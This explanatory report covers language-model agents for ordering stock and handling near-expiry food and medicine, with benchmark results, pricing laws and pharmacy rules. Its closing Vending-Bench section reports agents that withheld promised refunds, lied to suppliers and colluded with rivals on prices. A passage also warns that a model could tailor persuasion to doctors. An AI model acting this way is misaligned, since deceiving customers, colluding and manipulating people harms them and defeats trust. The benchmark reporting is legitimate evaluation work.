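| Human planners | 77,477 ± 1,170 | 113,766 ± 20,326 |

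In the basic case, the planners' orders cost about four times as much as the learning program's, but the three policies' costs varied two to three times as much as the planners'. Stranieri and colleagues report that, in general, the policies have lower average costs than the planners but greater variability. One exception occurs when a lost sale costs 10,000: the order-up-to rule then has both a lower average cost and a lower standard deviation than the planners.

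The fourfold gap is weak evidence about human skill, because the researchers fixed the planners' orders in advance, while the other policies' orders were based on current stock every month. They also designed the planners' schedule for the basic case and reused it unchanged in the other cases. No real planner would keep ordering for years while the warehouse filled up. The gap is better evidence for checking the stock before ordering than for replacing planners.

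The variability deserves more attention than the averages because it comes mainly from lost sales. The planners held a lot of stock and almost never ran out, whereas the cheaper policies sometimes did. The company says its planners must also consider the ethical and legal consequences of a stockout, so they may not judge by average cost alone. If so, the shortage cost of 100 may have been too low.

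No policy was best in every case. The plain order-up-to rule did worst with short-lived drugs. When a drug had a shelf life of three months, deliveries took 12 months and each lost sale cost 10,000, the rule's cost was 566% higher than the learning program's. With a shelf life of 24 months, the gap shrank to 10%. A pharmacy with next-day deliveries has an easier problem than this manufacturer's warehouse, because less stock can expire while the pharmacy waits for an order.

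### Do language models follow the ratio?

Human buyers tend to order too close to average demand, even when the costs call for much more or much less. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five language models for this and other human ordering biases. In the simplest test, a model ordered a one-period product for 20 rounds. The researchers measured the bias with a number α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

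An α of 0 means the model places the best order, while an α of 1 means it orders the average demand and ignores the costs. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 1 under one wording of the task and 0.925 under the other. GPT-4.1 scored 0.405. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, which means it moved away from the best order. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no such bias.

The best order for the medicine above is 135. If the biases shown by these scores carried over unchanged, GPT-4o would order about 100 and run out in half of periods. GPT-4.1 would order 121 and run out in about 15% of periods, and DeepSeek-V3 would order 87 and run out in 75%.

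People also tend to chase demand, ordering more after a busy day and less after a quiet one, even when one day's demand doesn't predict the next day's. The models did this less. Prompting them to think more carefully also reduced the first bias, cutting α for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from 0.70 to 0.255.

The models did badly in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each order from the next. Small changes in what customers buy tend to grow into large swings further up the chain, called the *bullwhip effect*. Zhao and colleagues measured it by dividing the standard deviation of demand at one level by that at the level below, so a ratio above 1 means the swings are growing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the best model in the one-period test, was the worst here, with ratios of 19 and 29. Showing the agents more information about their partners reduced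 Qwen's ratios from 14 to 4 and from 23 to 11. GPT-4o responded by copying its partners' orders.

A poor ordering policy can create a large surplus. In a longer test with uncertain demand and delivery times, Qwen held nearly seven periods' worth of stock on average and still ran out in 26% of periods. GPT-4.1 ran out about as often, in 25% of periods, while holding only 2.4 periods' worth. Nothing expired in this test, but ordering the way Qwen did would constantly waste a product that lasts five days.

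The five models came out between autumn 2024 and summer 2025. Many newer models reason at length before answering, and the result with the careful prompt suggests that this could reduce the first bias.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat newer evidence on whether models respond to costs. It used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, all fast, cheap models from the second half of 2025. The study set the critical ratio at 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95 and counted how often each method had stock left at the end of a period. An agent that follows the costs should have leftovers more often as the ratio rises. When Gemini 3 Flash placed the orders alone, it had leftovers in 73.6% of periods at the lowest ratio and 76.4% at the highest, while the formula's figure rose from 47.0% to 59.7%.

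Gemini therefore overstocked almost regardless of what a surplus cost. GPT-5 Mini held less stock but was only slightly more responsive to the costs, going from 54.4% to 58.1%. If a manager raises the excess cost to cut waste, such an agent's orders may hardly change, even though it has read the new figure.

### Combining a formula with a language model

Baek and colleagues built 1,320 test cases, each with one product. For 720 of them, they generated demand using ten patterns, such as steady demand, a sudden jump, a gradual decline or a seasonal cycle. The other 600 use 2019 weekly sales of 200 real products from the clothing chain H&M, together with dates and product descriptions. Orders arrive immediately in a third of the cases and after four periods in another third. In the rest, each order is equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never arrive.

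The formula is an order-up-to rule with a cap on each order of one period's average demand plus 1.64 standard deviations. Its forecast is the plain average of all past demand. The researchers combined it with a language model in four ways, and these are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Who does what | All cases | Generated demand, reliable delivery | H&M demand, reliable delivery | Some orders never arrive |
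|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Model forecasts, formula sets the order | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |
| Formula suggests, model sets the order | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |

A score of 1 means the shop met all demand and never had anything left over. The researchers count any overall loss as zero, so the averages don't show how bad the worst cases were.

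Giving the model the final decision produced the best overall score, but the advantage came entirely from cases where some orders never arrived. When every order arrived, letting the model forecast and the formula set the order worked better. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the same pattern. With GPT-5 Mini, all three methods that used the model scored about 0.46.

The model was most useful when demand moved in one direction. With a rising trend, the formula alone scored 0.626, and the formula with the model's forecasts scored 0.791. The model also used the calendar, forecasting that swimwear would sell in spring and not in November. It was weakest at keeping track of several deliveries at once. In cases with steady demand, a four-period delay and equal costs for shortage and surplus, the formula scored 0.519 and the model alone 0.015.

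One case with an H&M strap top shows why missing orders matter. In period 10, the formula counted 936 units as on their way and recommended ordering nothing. Gemini identified that the orders from periods 1, 3 and 4 had never arrived, though each was at least four periods old. It wrote them off, which left 390 units. With demand at about 230 a period, it estimated a shortfall of 300 and ordered 210. Missing orders are like phantom stock, except that the records wrongly show the units as on their way instead of on the shelf.

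This was a useful catch, but the model's instructions had told it that orders could disappear, that the formula couldn't detect this, and that it should flag overdue shipments. Ordinary code could do much the same by writing off any order that is several periods late, or by asking the supplier about it. With that fix, the case for letting the model set the quantity would be much weaker, and few shops lose a quarter of their orders in any case.

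In another case, the same kind of pattern-spotting led Gemini to a wrong forecast. Average demand stayed at 100, with a standard deviation of 25. After periods with sales of 122, 121 and 145, Gemini concluded that demand had risen and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. But the 145 was less than two standard deviations above the average, which is within normal random variation. Demand was then 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

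Gemini's notes made the mistake last longer. The model starts each period with no memory except the short notes it wrote earlier. It had recorded a lasting rise in demand, and when sales fell back, it kept revising that note instead of deleting it. By period 14 it was describing a "cooling of the earlier demand spike", although the spike had only ever been noise. Extra clothes ordered through a mistake like this can be sold later, but much of a surplus of fresh food would be thrown away.

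None of the 1,320 cases includes expiry, so the scores don't measure how well a method handles ageing stock. The agents also always know exactly how much stock they have, and they see how many units customers wanted even when the shelf was empty. Real shops usually know only what they sold. Every method would therefore probably do worse in a real shop than its score suggests.

### What people add

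Baek and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment in which 69 people managed three H&M products, a piece of swimwear, a blazer and a pair of trousers. Each person worked in a different way for each product. The scores use the same scale as before:

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula suggests, model decides | 0.482 |
| Formula suggests, person decides | 0.466 |
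| Formula and model suggest, person decides | 0.534 |
| Model decides, person can give guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People did best when they saw the model's recommendation and reasoning and then chose the quantity themselves. When they could only send the model advice every four periods, the score was no better than the model's alone. This suggests that, for a shop, approving each order works better than setting a general strategy and letting the agent order on its own, at least with this model and this way of giving advice.

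A higher average doesn't prove that people did better with the model than either could alone, because weak players might copy the model while strong players ignore it. The researchers therefore compared whole distributions of scores. Suppose that for 70% of people, the better of their own solo score and the model's score is below some mark, but only 10% of people who work with the model score below it. Then at least 60% must have done better with the model than either could alone. In the real data, this minimum was 60% for the swimwear, 30% for the blazer and 36% for the trousers. The margins of error are wide, and the interval for the blazer runs from 12% to 58%.

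A quarter of the trouser orders never arrived. The model sometimes missed this and followed the formula, but participants noticed and ordered more. They also helped by cutting blazer orders in summer and raising them before autumn. But each participant had one product at a time and could read the model's reasoning for every order, which a supermarket buyer with thousands of products can't do.

### Letting the model ask and a solver calculate

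*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) describes a system in which the language model does none of the calculation. It is for small businesses whose owners know their trade but couldn't write down a critical ratio. GPT-5 Mini interviews the owner and fills in a table of 12 items, including demand, lead time, the cost of holding stock and the cost of running out. It asks follow-up questions to resolve gaps and contradictions, such as whether a customer who finds the shelf empty will wait or go elsewhere.

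A separate program, the solver, then works out the ordering policy. It tries a reinforcement learning policy and a rule that tops up stock to a fixed level whenever it falls below a threshold. It chooses between them by average cost plus a share of the standard deviation, and the share depends on the owner's tolerance for risk. Another language-model agent explains the result.

Duan and colleagues' scale of risk tolerance, which runs from −10 to 10, would let an owner settle the trade-off in the Bristol Myers Squibb study by choosing a number. In that study's most expensive case, the learning program cost 1% less on average than the order-up-to rule, but the standard deviation of its cost was three times as large. A risk tolerance of 3 would select the order-up-to rule, and a tolerance of 5 would select the learning program. An owner choosing between 3 and 5 is unlikely to realise that the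 choice could affect how often patients go without a drug.

The system's costs were 32.1% lower than those of GPT-4o, which interviewed the user and worked out the orders itself. Giving GPT-4o the exact figures for the business didn't significantly improve its results, so the researchers conclude that its higher costs came from poor calculation rather than missing information. This fits Baek and colleagues' finding that the formula should set the quantity when deliveries are reliable. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model that could write and run its own code might close much of the gap.

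Duan and colleagues also simulated the owners in this test. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,184 replies from 66 people who had role-played store managers, so that it would give similarly vague and incomplete answers. A real pharmacist may be vague in other ways, especially about the harm a missed dose would cause.

The interview leaves out too much about goods that expire. The table has a single true-or-false entry for perishability and no place for shelf life or the number of units in each lot. Answers of "maybe three days" and "about a year" would both be recorded as "true", and the solver couldn't use that entry to work out how much stock will expire before the next delivery.

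## Deciding what to do with stock close to its expiry date

Even a sensible order can leave stock unsold near its expiry date, because demand varies. A stock agent then has six options, and some stop being available long before that date.

### Six options and when they close

| Option | What it costs | When it closes | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep at full price | Nothing now, but unsold units end up worthless | On the last day the shop or pharmacy may supply the goods | Yes, while other options remain open |
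| Mark down | The discount on units that would have sold anyway | The same day, though a late markdown has little time to work | The price can go back up, but units already sold are gone |
| Move to another site | Transport, staff time and the risk of spoiling chilled goods | When too few days remain to deliver and use the goods | Usually, by paying for a second trip |
| Return to the supplier | Shipping, fees and any part of the price the supplier keeps | On a date in the supplier's terms | Rarely |
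| Donate | Handling, and any sales the goods could still have made | Often well before expiry, because the recipient needs time to use the goods | Rarely |
| Destroy | Disposal fees, and any sales the goods could still have made | Never | No |

The agent should choose between options by comparing their future income and costs. It should ignore what the shop originally paid for the stock, because that money is gone whichever option it picks.

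The option to return a drug can close long before the drug expires. *Economic impact of pharmacist-led initiatives to minimize medication wastage costs* (Ueki, Kamachi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese hospital whose pharmacy returns or exchanges unopened drugs within six months of purchase. Most medicines have two to three years of shelf life when the hospital buys them, so the return window closes 18 to 30 months before they expire. An agent that first checks a drug 60 days before expiry has missed that window by more than a year.

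If a date or a count may be wrong, the agent can ask staff to quarantine the goods while someone checks. Staff can easily reverse the quarantine, but the goods get closer to expiry while it lasts.

### Thirty yoghurts

Suppose a shop has 30 tubs of yoghurt with three days left before they expire. At the full price of 2.00 it sells 6 a day, so it sells 18, takes in 36 and throws away 12. If it marks the price down to 1.40, it sells 10 a day, so it sells all 30 and takes in 42, which is 6 more than at full price.

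The agent's figures may be wrong, though, and small errors are enough to reverse the choice:

| What is really true | Revenue at 2.00 | Revenue at 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's figures are right | 36.00 | 42.00 |
| The shelf holds 25 tubs | 36.00 | 35.00 |
| The shelf holds 18 tubs | 36.00 | 25.20 |
| Full-price demand is 8 a day | 48.00 | 42.00 |
| Markdown demand is only 8 a day | 36.00 | 33.60 |

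If five of the tubs in the stock record are not on the shelf, the markdown is the wrong decision. In the British supermarket audit, nearly a quarter of stock records were off by more than five units, so an agent should ask for a shelf count before a large markdown. The count takes a minute and also shows the date on each tub.

Waiting a day before marking down can also help, because the agent can learn about demand from that day's sales. Suppose it thinks full-price demand is equally likely to be 6 or 8 a day. Marking down now earns 42, and keeping the full price throughout earns 42 on average. If today's sales revealed the true demand, the agent could wait and mark down tomorrow only if demand was 6. Waiting would then earn 40 if demand was 6 (12 today and 28 over the next two days), which is 2 less than marking down now, and 48 if demand was 8, for an average of 44. In practice the agent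 learns less than this from one day, because a product that sells 6 a day on average will sell 8 or more on about a quarter of days.

Some customers who buy a marked-down tub would otherwise have bought a fresh one at full price, and an agent that looks only at the old lot will miss this loss. Suppose fresh tubs cost the shop 1.20, so each lost full-price sale costs it 0.80 in profit. The markdown sells 12 extra tubs from the old lot and brings in 6 more. If eight of those 12 sales replace sales of fresh tubs, the shop loses 6.40 in profit on fresh tubs, which is 0.40 more than the markdown brought in.

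The discount also has to apply only to the old tubs. An electronic shelf label shows one price for the product, so lowering it discounts any fresh tubs behind the old ones too. Many shops therefore put a sticker with its own barcode on each old tub, which takes staff time. The till has to record the price with each sale. Otherwise the ordering program will treat 10 sales a day as normal demand and order too much next week, which leads to another markdown.

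### What markdowns achieve in practice

Robert Sanders, a marketing researcher at the University of California San Diego, used a grocery chain's data to estimate the effect of lowering prices as food ages. His 2024 article, *Dynamic Pricing and Organic Waste Bans*, estimates that this would cut waste by 21% and raise the chain's gross margin by 3%. Banning shops from sending food waste to landfill would cut waste by only 4%. These are a model's predictions based on real sales, and they show what well-chosen markdowns could do if the shop knows what stock it has and how old it is.

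Shops have published few controlled trials of markdown software, and many of the reported reductions in waste come from companies that sell it. A trial should compare similar stores over the same weeks and report profit and waste for the whole category, including stock that isn't close to expiry. Even then, the waste figures would leave out discounted food that customers throw away at home, because it counts as sold.

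Many shoppers worry that software that can cut prices will also raise them when the shop is busy. In a 2025 working paper, Stamatopoulos, Sanders and Bray found almost no sudden price rises at an American grocery chain, either before or after it installed electronic shelf labels. Other chains could still raise prices this way, and lawmakers have started to set limits.

### Laws on automated grocery prices

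The new American laws mainly target *surveillance pricing*, in which a seller uses personal data, such as purchase history or location, to set the price a person pays. A yellow sticker that offers every shopper the same discount uses no personal data. Mondaq's *Surveillance Pricing And Dynamic Pricing* (2026) lists end-of-day markdowns as generally lawful.

Maryland's law took effect on 1 October 2026. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), it stops delivery services and food shops of at least 15,000 square feet from using personal data to charge someone a higher price for food that is exempt from sales tax. The law does not cover promotions, loyalty benefits or prices based on supply. A shop that breaks the law has 45 days to fix the problem before the state can take action.

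As enacted, the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) does not require shops to keep prices fixed for at least one business day, although CBS News' *New Maryland law aims to prevent instant grocery price changes in stores* reported that it does. Such a rule would have prevented a second markdown on the last evening. The bill originally banned varying prices within a business day, but legislators replaced that with the ban on personalised prices.

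The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) goes further, covering any grocery price that varies with personal data, whether higher or lower, unless an exception applies. It allows discounts with public eligibility rules and voluntary loyalty programmes with uniform terms for members. An agent could therefore break the law by privately offering discounted yoghurt only to shoppers it predicted would refuse the full price.

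One exception in New Jersey's pricing rules, for prices that reflect the cost of serving different customers, allows only one price change every 24 hours. A markdown for everyone shouldn't need that exception, so the limit probably doesn't apply to it. No court has ruled on this, because the rules don't start until 1 August 2027, so a cautious shop may prefer to make only one cut a day.

New Jersey will also ban new electronic shelf labels for a year from 1 February 2027 while the state studies them, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections* (2026). Shops can repair or replace the labels they already have. In a shop without them, staff will need to put up each new price an agent chooses, which at least gives someone a chance to notice a bad one.

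Connecticut has also passed a ban, and since November 2025 New York has required a notice beside prices that an algorithm sets using personal data, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey’s Fair Price Protection Act Prohibits Surveillance Pricing For Groceries* (2026). New York's legislature has since voted to ban such prices. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) says the governor has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill, which would still allow pricing algorithms that don't use personal data if their use is disclosed. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reports that the city's council has passed a ban with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation.

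To prevent fake discounts, EU law normally requires a shop that announces a price cut to show the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. Member states can relax this rule for goods that spoil quickly, so an agent that works across several countries needs each country's version of the rule.

### The last dose, not the day of sale

A pharmacist receives a prescription for a 90-day supply of tablets, one a day. The pack on the shelf expires in 60 days. A check that compares today's date with the expiry date will pass the pack, and the patient will take the last 30 tablets after they have expired.

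The check has to use the day of the last dose:

last dose = day of first dose + days of supply − 1

The pharmacy should supply the pack only if the patient will take the last dose on or before the expiry date, or the beyond-use date if that is earlier. The patient may not start the pack on the day they collect it. If they still have ten days of tablets at home, they will start the new pack ten days later, and a 60-day supply could then run past the pack's date.

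Nobody can predict when a patient will take the last dose of some medicines. A patient may carry an adrenaline injector for a year and never use it, so a pharmacist has to set a minimum remaining shelf life for these products.

The last-dose test also changes what counts as near-expiry stock. If a pharmacy dispenses a drug only in 90-day supplies, its stock becomes unusable about 90 days before the printed date. An agent that plans to use up the tablets over the final 60 days will have no eligible patients. The pharmacy might still use them for 30-day prescriptions, or move them to a branch that has more of those. The agent must also use the earlier cut-off when it estimates how much stock will expire before the next delivery, or it will order too little.

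### Four antidote vials

A hospital holds four vials of an antidote with 60 days left. On average it uses two vials in that time, though poisonings are unpredictable. If they occur independently and each takes one vial, a Poisson distribution gives the probability of each level of demand:

| Vials needed in 60 days | Probability | Vials that expire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 4 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 3 |
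| 2 | 27.1% | 2 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 1 |
| 4 or more | 14.3% | 0 |

Multiplying each probability by the number left over and adding the results gives about 2.1 vials. This is slightly more than four minus two, because the hospital can't use more than four vials even if more patients need them.

An agent that only tries to reduce waste would send two of the hospital's four vials to a busier hospital. The first hospital would then have a 32% chance of needing more vials than it has within 60 days, compared with 5% if it kept all four. The expected waste is therefore part of keeping enough stock to be ready.

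The hospital may have to keep the vials for now anyway, to meet a required minimum stock. British guidance for emergency departments lists antidotes that should be available immediately and others that should be available within an hour. If the minimum is four, the agent may not remove any of the vials until replacements are on the shelf. It should order the replacements early enough to arrive before the old vials expire, and only then look for another hospital that could use the old ones.

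The hospital can also buy two vials now and two in six months, so that their expiry dates are usually further apart and it has fewer to replace at once. An agent that always waits for a cheaper bulk order would lose this benefit.

### Why expired medicine needs a fixed rule

An agent handling near-expiry medicine can err by discarding a good pack or by letting a pharmacy supply an expired one.

The pharmacy can usually estimate the loss from the first mistake. It loses the value of the pack, and in a shortage a patient may go without the medicine. The agent can weigh this loss against the cost of storage and transport, just as it weighs a surplus against a stockout when ordering.

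Many medicines remain effective well past their printed date. Lyon and colleagues reported in 2006 that an American programme had tested 3,005 lots of 122 medicines stored for the military and extended the expiry dates of 88% of those lots by at least a year. If a tablet is probably fine the day after it expires, a large penalty for supplying it might seem an adequate safeguard.

However, if the penalty for supplying expired medicine is finite, the agent will risk supplying it whenever discarding the stock would cost more than the expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 100,000 and the agent estimates a 5% chance that a vial with a blurred date has expired. The expected penalty is 5,000, so the agent will supply the vial if discarding it costs 8,000. The agent will therefore accept more risk to the patient when the drug is more expensive.

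The pharmacy is also unlikely to learn whether it chose the right penalty. Wasted stock appears in the accounts within weeks, but a patient whose medicine was too weak may just seem to respond badly to treatment. If managers or a learning program adjust the agent using the results they can see, they will gradually make it use older stock. The military's tests don't help with an individual pack either, because those medicines were kept in controlled storage and the pack may have spent a summer in a hot van.

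So the pharmacy should forbid the second mistake and let the agent minimise the cost of the first within that limit. A pack must have a confirmed expiry date and pass the last-dose test before it leaves the pharmacy. Software outside the agent should enforce both rules at the till or cabinet. In the blurred-date example, the agent would quarantine the vial and ask a pharmacist to read the date, which takes a few minutes and avoids the loss of 8,000.

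A fixed rule will sometimes waste good medicine, which matters most in a shortage. The agent can reduce the harm by acting earlier. It can reserve short-dated packs for short courses, stop returning usable stock for credit, and show pharmacists which branches have spare packs. If a regulator extends a lot's expiry date, as the FDA did with some EpiPens, the rule can use the new date once a pharmacist has verified it. During a shortage, the agent shouldn't send newly expired packs for destruction until someone has checked for an extension, because destruction can't be undone.

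### Returning, donating and destroying medicines

Suppliers set most return terms, so an agent needs the terms for each product. At the Japanese hospital, the wholesalers refuse returns of opened or temperature-controlled drugs, presumably because they can't tell how the hospital stored them. In the US, many manufacturers give credit for expired stock, often within a window from a few months before expiry to some months after. Pharmacies commonly send such stock to a *reverse distributor*, a company that handles returns and disposal.

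In the EU, a large buyer generally can't return unsold food to a smaller supplier without paying for it, unless the two agreed on this beforehand. Without this rule, an agent could lower its own waste figures by returning surplus yoghurt and leaving the dairy with the loss.

Food is easier to donate than medicine. Shops in the EU and UK can donate safe food after a "best before" date, but not after a "use by" date. US federal law protects good-faith food donors from most liability. Since 2016, France has required larger supermarkets to offer usable unsold food to charities.

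Most American states have laws that allow some donation of unused medicines, but the conditions differ. Programmes typically require sealed, unexpired packs, and many exclude controlled drugs. Under World Health Organization guidelines, medicines donated between countries should have at least one year of shelf life left on arrival, with some exceptions. Four antidote vials with 60 days left would normally not qualify. If donated medicines arrive too late to be used, a poorer health system has to pay to dispose of them.

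Expired medicines need proper disposal. US rules forbid healthcare facilities from putting medicines that count as hazardous waste down the drain, and many cancer drugs need separate handling. An agent can book a collection, but a person should confirm which packs go into the disposal container.

Controlled drugs have stricter rules. An American pharmacy can return them to the supplier, send them to a reverse distributor registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration, or destroy them itself under that agency's rules. Two employees must witness the destruction, and the drug must be impossible to recover afterwards. Moving strong opioids to another registered pharmacy requires an official order form. In Great Britain, an authorised witness must be present when a pharmacy destroys its own expired stock of the most tightly controlled medicines.

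When a box of morphine expires, the agent should change its status in the stock record to quarantined and leave the quantity unchanged. If the agent writes the box off on the expiry date, the box may sit in a locked cabinet for weeks without appearing in the count, and someone could steal it without causing a discrepancy.

### What reduced waste at a Japanese hospital

Most of what hospitals can do about expired medicine requires no AI. Ueki and colleagues studied a 678-bed university hospital that introduced five measures in October 2020. Pharmacists removed drugs that nobody had used for a year from the hospital's list and enforced a single procedure for returns. They also stopped stocking some rarely used, non-urgent drugs and ordered them only for a planned use or a prescription.

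The other two measures dealt with expensive waste, which the hospital defined as at least 50,000 yen (roughly $300) per case. Pharmacists told each department about costly drugs that would expire in less than six months and that its doctors might use. After each case of expensive waste, the department's staff had to report the cause and a remedy. One report concerned a cancer drug that staff had mixed for a patient who then developed a fever. In response, the hospital began checking patients' temperatures immediately before preparing the drug.

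The study compared 36 months before the change with 48 months after it, using an *interrupted time series*. This method fits a trend to the earlier months, extends it into the later ones, and measures two differences: an immediate drop and a change in slope. The main results, in yen, were:

| Cost of wasted medicine | Earlier trend, per month | Immediate change | Change in slope, per month | 95% interval for the change in slope |
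|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | +10,363 | −289,669 | −21,766 | −37,999 to −5,532 |
| Expired drugs | +15,508 | −187,956 | −23,820 | −34,530 to −13,111 |
| Expensive cases | +10,973 | −289,567 | −20,001 | −35,864 to −4,137 |

All three changes in slope were statistically significant, but none of the immediate changes was. This makes sense because drugs that the hospital overbought in 2019 were still going to expire in 2021, so better buying takes years to reduce waste. A shop or pharmacy that tests an agent for three months could easily miss the effect on medicines with a long shelf life.

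Ueki and colleagues estimate that the measures saved 38.5 million yen over four years. They assume that waste would otherwise have kept rising at the earlier rate, although the rise in total waste was not statistically significant. Their estimate also includes about 13.9 million yen from the immediate drop, which could have been due to chance. A simpler calculation multiplies the fall in average monthly waste, from 918,759 to 552,862 yen, by 48 months and gives a saving of 17.6 million yen, less than half their estimate.

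The hospital still had about 18 expired items a month on average, but their total monthly cost fell by 27%, so the items that expired were cheaper. Over half of the total fall in the cost of waste came from drugs that staff had prepared and then couldn't use because the treatment changed. The regression showed no significant change in that category when the measures began, so some of the fall may have happened without them.

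The evidence that waste from expired drugs stopped rising is fairly good, but nobody can tell which of the five measures was responsible, because they started together. The study also had no comparison hospital and overlapped with the pandemic. The hospital hired no extra pharmacy staff, though the researchers didn't measure how much time the work took.

An agent could take over much of this work, such as finding dormant drugs and tracking return windows. Messages to doctors need more care. The study measured financial effects and didn't test whether promoting near-expiry drugs changed treatment. A message saying that a drug is available is harmless enough, but a language model with the goal of reducing waste could tailor its arguments to each doctor and might persuade one to prescribe a drug that isn't the best choice. Pharmacists should use fixed wording and send the message only where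 the drug is already an appropriate treatment.

### Short-dated deliveries in Ethiopia

In other places, medicine is already close to expiry when it arrives. *Pharmaceutical Wastage in Public Health Facilities of Ethiopia* (Bayked, Debeb and colleagues, 2026) covers records from two hospitals and 15 health centres in the country's north-west over three Ethiopian fiscal years, from about July 2019 to July 2022. The waste rate was 4.0%, and expiry accounted for about 98% of the wasted value.

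The researchers calculated this rate by dividing the value of wasted goods by the combined value of opening stock and goods received. Over three years, this counts medicine again each time a pharmacy carries it over into a new year. The rate is therefore lower than waste as a share of purchases, so a pharmacy that measures waste against purchases can't compare its figure directly with the 4.0%. The annual rate fell from 4.7% in the first two years to 3.0% in the third, still above the national target of less than 2%.

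About three-quarters of the 121 staff surveyed agreed that deliveries of nearly expired products contributed to waste. In interviews, some said the national supply service sent large quantities of short-dated products. One head of pharmacy said that if he refused these items, the supplier would withhold the other medicines on the same voucher, so he accepted stock he knew would expire before anyone used it.

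These explanations come from staff, who may prefer to blame the supplier, though they also blamed their own facilities for poor forecasts and a lack of accountability. The records offer some support for their account. Staff said that supplies for public health programmes were especially likely to arrive in bulk or with short dates, and these supplies made up about 63% of the value of expired goods.

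If a facility doesn't choose what arrives, a better ordering formula can't prevent stock from expiring. The agent can still check each delivery on the day it arrives, comparing its remaining shelf life with expected use. If a health centre receives 200 packs with four months left and uses 20 a month, about 120 will expire. Staff then have evidence for a complaint and four months to find someone else who can use the surplus.

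About three-quarters of the staff also blamed the lack of a system for moving nearly expired stock between facilities. Software with access to stock data from several sites could quickly find centres able to use the surplus. If one nearby centre could use 50 of the surplus packs in time and another could use 30, moving them would cut the expected waste from 120 packs to 40. But someone would still have to authorise the transfer and deliver the packs, and each centre would need stock records accurate enough to confirm that it needed them.

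## How agents fail over months of simulated trading

Some ordering mistakes cost nothing for months. Suppose a shop sells 40 tubs of yoghurt a day, each tub lasts 14 days, and the agent orders 44 a day without subtracting what is already on the shelf. If customers always take the oldest tub, the surplus grows by four a day and nothing expires until day 154, so a three-month trial would record no waste. By day 154 the shop holds 616 tubs, and it throws away four every day from then on.

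Language-model agents also have trouble remembering. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. In a long run, the oldest messages drop out, and the agent has to rely on its own notes. A wrong note can then distort orders for weeks, as Gemini's notes about an imaginary rise in demand did. Mistakes also change the data the agent learns from. If it sets a price too high, sales fall, and it may conclude that nobody wants the product.

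Researchers give agents a simulated business to run for months of simulated time. The simulations below cover vending machines, a supermarket and an importer. A pharmacy agent would face the same delayed costs and memory limits, but none of these tests includes prescriptions or harm to patients, so the scores don't apply to pharmacy agents.

### Vending-Bench

This kind of testing began to spread in February 2025, when *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of one simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson work at Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders from them by email, and tells a second agent, which stands in for a worker on site, to fill the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The model sees only the last 30,000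 tokens (words or pieces of words), but it can save notes.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. Its worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. A person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. Every model, averaged over its runs, stopped making sales before the end.

Sonnet's shortest run shows how a small error can grow. The first agent treated a delivery as complete before it had arrived, so the second agent had nothing to put in the machine. The first agent also got the rule for business failure wrong, using ten days without sales instead of ten days without paying the fee. It emailed urgent appeals to executives who didn't exist and announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Waiting for the delivery and trying again would probably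 have solved the problem.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when runs collapsed and when the context window filled up, and they conclude that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns. The timing does suggest that losing old messages isn't the trigger, and that a larger context window alone wouldn't prevent such failures. But memory problems could still contribute, because an agent can also overlook or misread a message that is still in its window.

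The scoring did little to penalize agents for buying too much, because unsold stock counted towards the score at its wholesale price. In its most successful run, Sonnet kept ordering new products instead of using what was already in the storeroom. A real shop would have had to sell those products before they expired.

### Unpaid refunds and price-fixing

The models in that test are now far out of date, and newer ones stay on task much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes its successor, in which the agent runs its machine for a simulated year and has to deal with late deliveries and suppliers who try to exploit it. Each model's score is its average over five runs. In a variant called Arena, several agents run competing machines.

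*Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so even a model that kept going all year missed most of the available profit.

Some of Opus 4.6's methods were dishonest. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired item, the agent promised one and then didn't pay, reasoning that every dollar counted. It told suppliers that it would buy only from them while it was also buying from others. In Arena, it persuaded its competitors to agree on prices, which would normally be illegal for real shops.

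Later models seem to behave similarly, though the evidence is second-hand. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page that tracks news about the company, reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* ranks Claude Opus 4.7 first on Vending-Bench and lists collusion and lying among the problems Andon Labs has found.

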